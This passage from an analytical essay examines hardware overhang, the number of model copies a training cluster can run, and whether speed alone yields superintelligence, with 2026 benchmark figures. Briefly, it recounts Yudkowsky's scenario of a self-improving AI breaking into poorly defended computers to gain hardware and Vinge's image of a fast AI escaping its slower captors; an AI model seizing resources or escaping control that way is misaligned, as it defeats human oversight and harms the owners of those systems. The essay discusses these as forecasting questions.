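The desktop guess holds up better if it is only about running a mind. A fast desktop of 2008 had a peak speed of about 10^11 FLOP per second and perhaps 4 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-4B, a small language model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 4 billion parameters and takes up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The old desktop could run it at a few word fragments a second. Qwen3-4B answers about 73% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while GPT-3, which has more than forty times as many parameters, got 44%.

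Computers of 2008 could therefore have run much better programs than anyone then knew how to make, but they could not have trained them. Alibaba trained the model on about 36 trillion word fragments, which takes roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The 2008 desktop would have needed more than 270,000 years to do this.

A typical 1996 desktop, with 16 megabytes of memory, could hold about 30 million parameters at 4 bits each. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft showed that networks with fewer than 10 million parameters can write coherent stories in a small child's vocabulary. This was surprising for such small networks, but they are still far less capable than a human mind.

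Yudkowsky's claim that a human-level mind could fit into an old desktop remains untested, since nobody can rule out such a design. He was wrong about how AI would progress, because he expected insight to matter most and large computers to be optional. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that the growth of computing between 2012 and 2020 would have astonished anyone who had believed him. He did allow for the exception that occurred, in which a large agency ran its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

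### A surplus waiting for the method

People who thought the software would be hard to write had reason to expect surplus hardware. In 1993 Vinge expected the software to lag well behind the hardware, and he thought the opposite order, with a human-equivalent mind running slowly on weaker machines, was farfetched. He wrote that the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers, who would remember their earlier models as "catatonic" and think they had only been adjusting a few parameters.

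Shulman and Sandberg turned this expectation into a conditional forecast. They assumed that an AI's effective intelligence grows with the hardware it runs on, since more hardware allows a faster mind, a larger one or more copies. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg considered two cases.

In the early case, the software is fairly easy, so human-level AI arrives as soon as somebody can afford a big enough computer. The first such AI uses the whole computer and its makers have little left over for copies, so an intelligence explosion can grow only about as fast as the hardware supply. In the late case, the software takes decades longer, and hardware improves in the meantime. The AI's makers can then run many copies of it, or run it at great speed, from the first day it works.

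Suppose that affordable computing power doubles every two years. An AI that arrives when affordable hardware can run only one copy of it will have two copies after two years and 32 after ten. An AI that arrives twenty years later will start with 1,024 copies. Shulman and Sandberg's version of the hardware argument allows twenty years for the software to catch up.

Sandberg concluded that anyone who expects AI to arrive late, as sceptics about software do, should also expect it to arrive suddenly. He found it hard to argue consistently for a late but smooth arrival. He also thought a sudden arrival would be more dangerous, because society would be unprepared and whoever built AI first would be tempted to skimp on safety.

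The late case depends on two assumptions. The first is that the amount of hardware a mind needs stays fixed while researchers look for the method. If they find a wasteful method that only works on the huge computers of the day, there will be little surplus hardware. The second is that no weaker version of the method is useful before the full version works. If useful weaker versions come first, their makers will use up the spare hardware on those, leaving little for the final version.

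The history of neural networks gives a partial test. The table shows how long each model's training would have taken on the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list at the time, based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and each machine's Linpack speed.

| Model | Date | Fastest listed supercomputer | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | Sequoia | 29 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Summit | 24 days |
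| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Frontier | 7 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | El Capitan | 9 years |

The later machines would be perhaps ten times faster at the lower precision that AI uses, which would cut Grok 4's time to about a year but still leave a steep trend.

When AlexNet showed that deep learning worked, far more computing power was available than its training had used. Sandberg had named Sequoia, then still being built, as the kind of machine whose successors might run the first human-level AI. In 100 days, Sequoia could have done about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's training took. Nothing sudden followed, because developers took until about 2020 to train a model with that much computation. They first had to learn how to train bigger networks, spread the work over thousands of chips, collect enough text, and then get funding.

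The hardware surplus let training computation grow far faster than chips improved, but this produced eight years of rapid growth instead of a jump. AlexNet was a long way from human-level AI, so this doesn't refute the late case, though it counts against the assumption that nothing useful works until human-level AI arrives.

By the 2020s the early case described fairly well how the leading companies use hardware. They use about as much as they can get, but they spread it over experiments, several models and millions of customers, so no single training run takes all of it. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview of AI chips, demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds a shortage likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through long texts. The early case's prediction of a gentle takeoff has not yet been tested, because human-level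 AI in the strict sense has not arrived.

Even without idle machines, one developer could gain hardware quickly by taking it from others. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improved itself too slowly to matter until it broke into poorly defended computers across the Internet or rented more cloud computing power. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical. He also admitted that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast at improving itself.

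There is now a lot of hardware that an AI could try to acquire. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories. It has paying users who would notice if it vanished, so renting or buying it seems more realistic than stealing it. OpenAI increased its computing power about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, the leading companies are gradually absorbing the rest.

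### One training run, many copies

Sandberg's clearest mistake, as simple arithmetic shows, was to expect that the first human-level AI would leave its makers with "not much extra computing power" for copies.

Suppose a language model has N parameters and learns from D tokens, or word fragments. The model takes about 2N operations to produce one token, because it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Training does the same forward calculation, then works backwards to find corrections to the parameters, which takes another 4N or so. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND in total.

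If training lasts T seconds, the cluster of chips must perform 6ND/T operations per second. One copy that produces r tokens a second needs 2Nr. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of copies the same cluster can run once training ends:

copies = (6ND / T) ÷ (2Nr) = 3D / (T × r)

The size of the model cancels out. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds), with each copy producing 50 tokens a second:

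3 × 1.5 × 10^13 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 50) ≈ 115,000 copies

The number is large because the model trains on so much text. At 50 tokens a second, processing 15 trillion tokens would take about 9,500 years. Training on them takes three times as much computation as processing them alone, and the developers want to finish in three months, so they need a very large cluster. They still have that cluster after training.

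Sandberg's picture fits brain emulations better than systems that must learn from scratch. A scanned brain has already done its learning, so a computer just powerful enough to run one emulation has no capacity for a second. Training a system from scratch can leave spare capacity, even if the system learns as efficiently as a person. Compressing thirty years of human experience into 90 days would take a machine about 120 times as fast as a brain, and that machine could then run about 120 such minds at normal speed. Language models need far more training material than people do, so their training overhang is far larger.

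In 1998, Moravec correctly pictured factory supercomputers learning once on behalf of many cheap robots. Sandberg's expectation about copies got the mechanism wrong because he didn't separate the computation needed to create a mind from the computation needed to run it.

The figure of 115,000 is a theoretical ceiling because it assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, which they usually don't. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which must also hold everything the copy has read so far. Operators run many copies together so that each fetch serves all of them, but long texts fill the memory and limit how many copies fit.

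Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens using roughly 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 8 bits per parameter, the model fits on a machine with eight of these chips. Running 115,000 copies on the training chips would mean about 58 copies and 2,900 tokens a second on each machine. That load is ambitious for long documents, and a few tens of thousands of copies would be a safer estimate.

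Chip designers are working on the problem. Epoch AI now measures capacity for running models by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The formula also describes an older kind of training. Developers now use much of their computing power to have models attempt problems and learn from the results, which means running the model as part of training it. That adds to the size of the training cluster, so the formula may understate the number of copies. On the other hand, recent models often produce thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before they answer, so each copy gets less done than its speed suggests. The number of copies also depends on the speed chosen for each one. At about three tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech, the same cluster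 could in theory run nearly two million copies.

A more serious caveat is that all 115,000 copies know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. Today's models also still need people to check their work, and running more copies of a model that can't quite do a job doesn't get the job done. The economist Phil Trammell adds, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of capable virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

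So far companies have used these copies mainly to serve customers. The training overhang exists, and it helps explain how a new model can reach millions of people within days of release, but it has not yet caused the sudden jump in research that pre-2012 writers feared. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* predicts that once AI can fully automate AI research, developers will soon be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The arithmetic supports that forecast, provided the automated researchers are good enough.

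### Falling cost for the same ability

The number of copies also rises after the model is finished, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to get the same ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

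The most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop. Costs fell fastest for mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly for games, by a factor of 7 to 10.

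The cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the annual drop is 75-fold at first and 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins and doesn't mean that a given chip can do more.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. Even at that rate, a cluster that could run 115,000 copies of a model could run the equivalent of about 345,000 copies after one year, with no new chips.

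One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall came from investors covering AI companies' losses. This subsidy would distort the trend only if it had grown relative to the true cost, which it might have. Another reader pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly. This seems right, and it matters for the overhang because 100,000 cheap copies are of limited use if each needs a person to supervise it.

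More efficient models have also given old hardware new abilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. In 2020, GPT-3 needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, as much as 35 of that year's RTX 3080 gaming cards had in total. One of those cards can now run a model that beats GPT-3 on most tests. In hindsight, then, the hardware of 2020 had an old-machine overhang, though developers needed far larger computers to discover it.

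### Starting early and pausing

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive made a version of Shulman and Sandberg's conditional part of the company's strategy, as a reason to build AI quickly (Altman, 2023). He wrote that the safest course combined early AI with a slow takeoff. He thought AI that arrived sooner would be more likely to take off slowly, "due to less of a compute overhang", and that a slow takeoff would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

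Their argument assumes that hardware would grow regardless of AI. That was largely true in 2010, when chip makers served games, offices and phones, but the AI boom changed it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and companies are buying those chips because AI works. Starting early used up an existing surplus, but it also led companies to fund far more hardware than would otherwise exist. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. Critics pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang he had warned about.

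The same reasoning led to an objection to pausing AI development. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang", because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. Developers would then catch up all at once when the moratorium ended.

The size of that jump depends on what happens to chips in the meantime. Suppose a ban stops the largest training runs from growing for five years. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold a year and budgets stayed the same, developers could afford runs about seven times as large when the ban ended. If companies kept buying chips at the present rate, runs could be about 100 times as large. Without a ban, runs growing fivefold a year would have become about 3,000 times as large. The jump would therefore equal one to three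 years of ordinary growth, which is large enough to worry about but would still leave training runs well below the size they would have reached without a ban.

A ban on large training runs would also let better algorithms accumulate, though researchers might not recognise some of them without large runs to test them. A ban that covered chip production would leave a much smaller overhang. Sandberg raised that possibility in 2010 but dismissed it by asking who would want to slow down Moore's law.

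In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that had stalled while their inputs improved and then jumped back to their old trend, and he found no convincing case. This is only mild evidence against a jump after a pause, because few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on one input that keeps improving for other customers. Neural networks before 2012 may be the closest case, and they took about eight years to catch up.

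### Whether a brain-like method could bring it back

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes still expects an overhang in its strongest form. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that some other method will. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The genome that specifies it is small, and humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to its design. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered.

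Byrnes guesses that such an AI would need only one gaming graphics card to think at human speed, and that the same card could train it from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. The data centres built for language models would then already hold enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level minds when someone found the method. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips and could run about 15 million of these minds if each H100 did the work of ten gaming cards.

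If the decisive method needs little hardware, every data centre that companies build for language models adds to the overhang. This is Shulman and Sandberg's late case with a much bigger hardware surplus, and it undermines Altman's reason for hurrying.

Byrnes's hardware estimate is very optimistic. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A card running at 10^14 FLOP per second would take about 290 days to do a thousandth of that. By Moravec's estimate, which is on the low side, a human brain does 25 times as much computation in its first twenty years as the card would in those 290 days. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must do much less useful work than Moravec thought, or a program must learn much more efficiently than a child. The result must also fit into the 32 gigabytes of a gaming card, about one three-thousandth of the memory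 Moravec allowed for the brain's synapses.

Byrnes gives a fair answer to the objection that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. He admits that such oversights are rare, but lists a few inventions that could have been made years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize and might, for all anyone knew, have a short proof. In November 2026 Alpöge proved it with the help of Claude, a language model, and the proof passed Lean's checks. The proof weakens his example by showing that language models can already help find ideas that people have missed. Byrnes grants that they will probably help in the search for the new method, but he groups them with earlier research tools such as Google.

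The two assumptions behind the late case also matter for hardware overhang. Byrnes expects almost no warning, with at most about 30 person-years of research between the first impressive result and superintelligence. Deep learning gave years of warning because weak versions were useful and attracted money. A brain-like method might do the same, and companies would then use their spare chips on its early versions.

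Old computers already run programs that would have seemed impossible when people bought them, so the low hardware requirement in Byrnes's argument is not enough reason to dismiss it. The argument depends on a new learning method, unlike that of language models, which has not yet appeared, and his forecast is not yet tested. He put human-level AI at probably five to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, and Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to do the same. If a program trained on one graphics card ever learns that quickly, the strong version of the overhang will deserve very serious consideration.

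## Superintelligence through speed alone

Spare computing power can make one mind faster instead of running more copies of it. Vinge considered this in 1993 while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. He asked his audience to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, held by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for a prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years, or a couple of minutes of the captors' time.

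Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity"; later writers call a mind capable of it a speed superintelligence. By "strong superhumanity" he meant something more than a human mind with a faster clock, though he found it hard to say what. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He also thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which a mind running at a million times human speed would live through in about a day.

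A dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. This became a standard argument against expecting too much from fast hardware, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists it among the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to the singularity.

Vinge's dog analogy is weaker when applied to a sped-up person. In 1998 Hanson gathered about a dozen responses to Vinge's essay, and two of them, his own and Damien Sullivan's, questioned whether minds above ours would differ from us as we differ from dogs. Hanson argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can, someone could explain a more capable mind to them, if slowly. Sullivan argued that a person with enough time and memory can work through any computation, so a greater mind would differ from ours only in speed and memory, as one computer differs from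 another. If they were right, a fast human-like mind could do most of what a superintelligence could, and speed matters more than Vinge supposed. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition.

### Bostrom's doublings

Bostrom turned weak superhumanity into a forecast in 1998. He considered a case in which AI reaches human level and nobody improves its software again. If the hardware doubles in speed after 18 months, the same AI will think twice as fast. After a few more doublings, it will be what he called a "weak superintelligence", with about the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed. At his rate, the AI would think 8 times as fast after four and a half years, about 100 times after ten years and 1,000 times after fifteen. Reaching Vinge's factor of a million would take thirty years.

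In 2005 Bostrom applied the same reasoning to uploads. A copied brain would at first work exactly like the original, but its owners could run it faster, and they might later improve its design.

The argument is attractive because it needs no new ideas about intelligence. But a weak superintelligence doesn't obviously meet Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. An average person given a thousand years might still not produce the general theory of relativity.

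Bostrom also relied on three unstated assumptions: that better hardware makes each mind faster, that the AI's makers use the improvement for speed rather than to build a bigger model or serve more customers, and that slow thinking is what delays results.

In August 2000, he came close to questioning the link between hardware and speed when he changed his measure of computing power because computers were becoming more parallel. But he didn't revise his argument about speed, and clock speeds later stalled.

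### The early objections

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko made the bluntest objection among the 1998 responses. He supposed that computers could already model a small insect's intelligence and would have a million times the speed and memory in forty years. Without better design methods, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Bostrom assumed an AI that had already reached human level, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it does apply to any system below that level, which includes every system of 2026.

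The philosopher Max More agreed with Bostrom that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, but he doubted that it would change much. A very fast human mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get slower people to cooperate. It would also have a person's limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. He thought a few such minds would make little visible difference, while millions working together would bring impressively swift progress but still no sharp break with the past.

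Hanson objected on economic grounds. Faster thinking lowers the cost of producing anything that requires thought, but if that cost falls once, world output jumps once and then grows at its old rate. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, for example, a 20% jump equals about six years of growth.

Bostrom could point out that his speed-up repeats every 18 months, though each repetition would help less than the one before because thinking would take up a smaller share of the remaining time. His case would be stronger if faster AI researchers also sped up AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that even a linear speed-up might make that research dangerously fast.

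Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the waiting objection its best-known name in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He used the word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example was ageing. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. The missing data must come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. He accepted that an AI could simulate a cell at high speed, but scientists would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

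Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examined how speed affects an agent that observes its surroundings and acts on them. If the agent and its surroundings both run ten times as fast, the only difference is that everything takes a tenth as long by an outside clock. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent learns more before each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but it receives less new information relative to the thinking it does. Hutter expected the extra thinking to improve its decisions, but he suspected a limit to how much any mind can learn from limited information.

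He also asked whether a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but takes longer. He didn't think speed and intelligence could be separated cleanly, because many AI programs give better answers the longer they run.

### How fast AI systems work in 2026

Language models write much faster than people. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a speed of 62.2 tokens a second for that model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports 52.8 for the cheaper Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* (2026) reports 78.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the leading Chinese model. The table converts these figures to words, at three quarters of an English word per token, and compares them with typical adult speeds.

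| Writer or reader | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Person typing | 50 |
| Person speaking | 150 |
| Person reading silently | 240 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,800 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,500 |

Fable 5.1 writes about 12 times as fast as a person reads and 56 times as fast as a person types, which amounts to four to six of Bostrom's doublings. He expected a human-level mind to come before the speed, but language models were already faster than any typist when they could barely write a coherent page. If one reaches human level in the strict sense, it will probably be a weak superintelligence immediately, without more hardware.

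Hidden reasoning can add minutes before an answer starts. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late November 2026, the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, took more than three minutes to begin an answer. At Fable 5.1's speed, a model could generate about 12,000 tokens of reasoning in that time, or some 9,000 words. Fable 5.2 took an average of 41.5 minutes per task.

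Operating a computer is slow too, because the model has to look at the screen after each action before choosing the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and succeeds on 72.6% of the tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and succeeded on 65.7%. The newer model arrived within months, too soon for faster chips to explain much of the difference, so the speedup came mainly from better software, which Bostrom's argument leaves out.

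Chislenko's insect example is also relevant to tasks these models cannot do at any speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. This is a large improvement, but delivering the other 58.7% sooner would not help the clients, because the work would still be a failure.

### Where the hardware gains went

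Better hardware can make a single model faster. But a language model produces its tokens in order, each depending on those before it, so a thousand chips can't write a thousand parts of one sentence at once. The delay in fetching parameters from memory therefore matters more than the number of chips. To shorten this delay, Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, puts the memory right beside the processors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalled an October 2024 demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens a second, about 32 times Fable 5.1's speed. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a model that writes 1,000 tokens a second.

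Most developers have used their hardware gains for things other than speed. DeepSeek advertised 60 tokens a second for its V3 model in December 2024. If speed had doubled every 18 months, its successor would have reached about 130 after 20 months. V4 Pro reached 78.1, but it is a much more capable model. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and uses 49 billion of them for each token, about a third more than V3 does.

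Anthropic made a similar choice. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at twice the price of its Opus models, and Willison wrote that the model "feels big", in speed and cost among other things. Its successor, Fable 5.1, also did more work on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its main charges, for rereading stored text, by 75%.

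The fastest models are far less capable. K2 Horizon 375B, one of the two fastest that Artificial Analysis has measured, scores 18 on the company's intelligence index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2.

Customers can pay extra for speed. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, or $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. An operator can usually speed up each reply by serving fewer customers at once on the same chips, which leaves less capacity for others. The premium has fallen: Anthropic's first fast mode, in February 2026, normally cost six times the standard price. At Bostrom's rate of hardware improvement, it would take about two years for a model to become 2.5 times as fast, but customers can now get that speedup immediately by paying double.

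Bostrom's argument about what follows human-level AI has not yet been tested. His assumption that hardware gains would go into speed has mostly been wrong so far, because developers found that customers valued better answers more than quicker ones. Developers could still decide to put the gains into speed. People can't read 2,800 words a minute, but programs that work unattended can use any speed they get, and they are now a large part of the business.

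### What extra thinking time is worth

A mind that runs ten times as fast does ten days of thinking each calendar day. Researchers can test how much the extra thinking time helps without faster chips, by letting a model think for longer and seeing whether its answers improve. Developers now sell models with several levels of reasoning effort, so this experiment is easy to run.

The testing company Vals.ai tried Claude Opus 5 at all five of its levels on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports the scores:

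| Reasoning level | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 76.7% |
| Medium | 82.0% |
| High | 89.8% |
| Extra high | 88.3% |
| Maximum | 88.4% |

Raising the thinking setting from low to high cut the failure rate from 23.3% to 10.2%. Settings above high cost much more and didn't reduce failures further. GPT-6 Astra also gained little from its highest setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, moving from the second-highest setting to the highest increased the time per task from 9.4 to 19.2 minutes and raised the model's intelligence index score from 55 to 57.

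Hutter had predicted this pattern in general terms. He wrote that, with more computation, programs for simple, well-defined problems can reach the best possible answer, while programs for realistic, complicated problems tend to level off below it. Scores may level off partly because some tasks in any benchmark are faulty, so nobody can score 100%. Much longer thought may also help on harder problems. But a model that has misunderstood a task usually keeps misunderstanding it when given more time.

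In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a law that would prevent the singularity, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, the most that software can achieve grows with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of power adds the same amount. He didn't claim that the law was true, but he suggested how to tell. If programmers kept engineering large systems piece by piece, he would bet that the law held. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for their most powerful machines, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe as animals. AlexNet, a network of artificial neurons, won the ImageNet contest fourteen years later. Vinge's foresight was impressive, although the gains from longer reasoning look more like the logarithmic growth in his imagined law.

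Memory also limits long thought. Fable 5.2 can hold about a million tokens in its context at once. At 62 tokens a second, its own output would fill that space in four and a half hours, after which it has to summarise its notes and drop the rest. If the same model ran a thousand times as fast, it would fill the space in 16 seconds. A person who thinks about a problem for years also learns from it, but a language model's parameters don't change after training. Until models can retain what they learn from their own work, a very fast one is likely to end up repeating itself, like Vinge's tape loop.

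### A thousand agents or one fast thinker

Developers can also get more thinking done by running many agents at once. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can work on a loosely defined engineering problem for days while coordinating hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, each working on its own part. At 60 tokens a second each, a thousand subagents write 60,000 tokens a second, as much as a single model running a thousand times as fast.

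In principle, a single thinker that runs a thousand times faster than a person is better than a thousand people working in parallel. It can do their jobs one after another in the same total time, and it doesn't have to brief colleagues. If every step of an argument depends on the step before, only one of the thousand people can work at a time. Many agents can therefore replace one fast mind only when the work divides into parts that don't depend on each other, such as searching a thousand documents or testing a thousand small changes to a program.

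Agents can also all attempt the same problem. If each has a 10% chance of solving it and their attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will succeed (1 − 0.9^10), and a 99% chance that at least one of 44 will. The real gain is smaller because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but hard for a business plan.

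Human organisations are mixed evidence of how far this can go. More observed that a community of people can keep up with one much faster AI by dividing the work. Hutter pointed out that ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but he saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and the quality of the outcome. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for readers of Bostrom's later book, adds that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. Bostrom had refused to count such groups as superintelligences, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

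A user can have a conversation with an agent that directs a thousand others. Vinge allowed for a mind of this kind in his reply to Hanson. It would have something like extraordinarily good intuition, and would be more creative and competent than any person. Its decision-making part "might not appear to be much deeper than a human" but would draw on a vast internal society of lesser agents. The leading systems of 2026 resemble this mind more than Vinge's prisoner, although they fall well short of it.

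### Thinking time and waiting time

Amdahl's law, which *HEPP* applied to computers that share out a calculation, also sets a limit on how much a fast mind can speed up a project. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the project and the thinker becomes *s* times as fast, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a team needs 100 days to develop a new battery material. It spends 60 days planning, calculating and analyzing, and 40 days waiting for samples to bake and for test cells to charge and discharge.

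| Speed of thought | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 times | 6 days | 40 days | 46 days | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 0.6 days | 40 days | 40.6 days | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5 seconds | 40 days | 40 days | 2.5 |

The team can't finish more than two and a half times as quickly, however fast it thinks. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. The team could finish a thousand times as quickly only if waiting took up less than a thousandth of the project's original duration.

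The law assumes that the list of steps stays the same, but a fast thinker has good reason to change it. With plenty of time to think between experiments, the team could skip those unlikely to teach it much, or run several at once. If this halved the waiting to 20 days, a team that thought 100 times as fast would finish in 20.6 days, almost five times as quickly as before. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, a possibility on which Vinge based his case for rapid progress. He argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution because they can test ideas in their heads, while evolution has to try out each design in the real world. He expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to bring an equally large change.

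Some projects involve almost no waiting on the outside world. PostQuantum.com reported that in September 2026 the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, a test of the codes that protect internet traffic, rose from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896 within 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition set the first record with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the second with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. They could test each change by running the program, and anyone can check the final answer by multiplying two numbers. The factoring took a lot of computer time, but more computers can shorten that kind of wait.

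The same autumn, amateurs solved dozens of historical ciphers with AI. The news agency AFP reported that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Ciphers suit a fast thinker because the evidence is already on the page and a wrong guess usually produces gibberish straight away.

Kelly's essay quotes an enthusiast's scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours, then orders the proteins it needs by mail. Kelly considered this a clear case of thinkism. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and it now takes minutes or hours to do what once took a laboratory months or years. Kelly was too pessimistic about this example, but fast computation could replace further experiments because AlphaFold had learned from well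 over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century.

Faster thinking doesn't remove the wait for data that don't exist yet. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, spent about a decade with his colleagues working out how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria. The DNA travels in the shells of viruses that infect bacteria, and the team's experiments showed that it can enter different species by picking up tails from different viruses. Before the team published this, Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose research ideas, the same question. Within two days it returned several hypotheses, with the team's answer at the top. It had help from an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the solution. The other hypotheses were also plausible, and only years of work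 with live bacteria had shown which one was right. If the co-scientist had been a thousand times as fast, it would have needed about three minutes instead of two days, but the experiments would have taken just as long.

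## AI that speeds up its own improvement

In most fields, faster thinking only brings results sooner. The results of research on computers and AI can also make the next round of thinking faster or better. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion relied on this feedback but didn't establish how long each round would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine could keep improving itself forever, but more and more slowly.

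### Four years to infinity

Hanson made that objection on the Extropians list in 1996. He wrote that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it, and that nobody knew enough to rule this out.

Yudkowsky (1996) answered with arithmetic. Computing power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it will double every two *subjective* years, or two years as the researchers experience them. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a single calendar year and the one after that takes six months:

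2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

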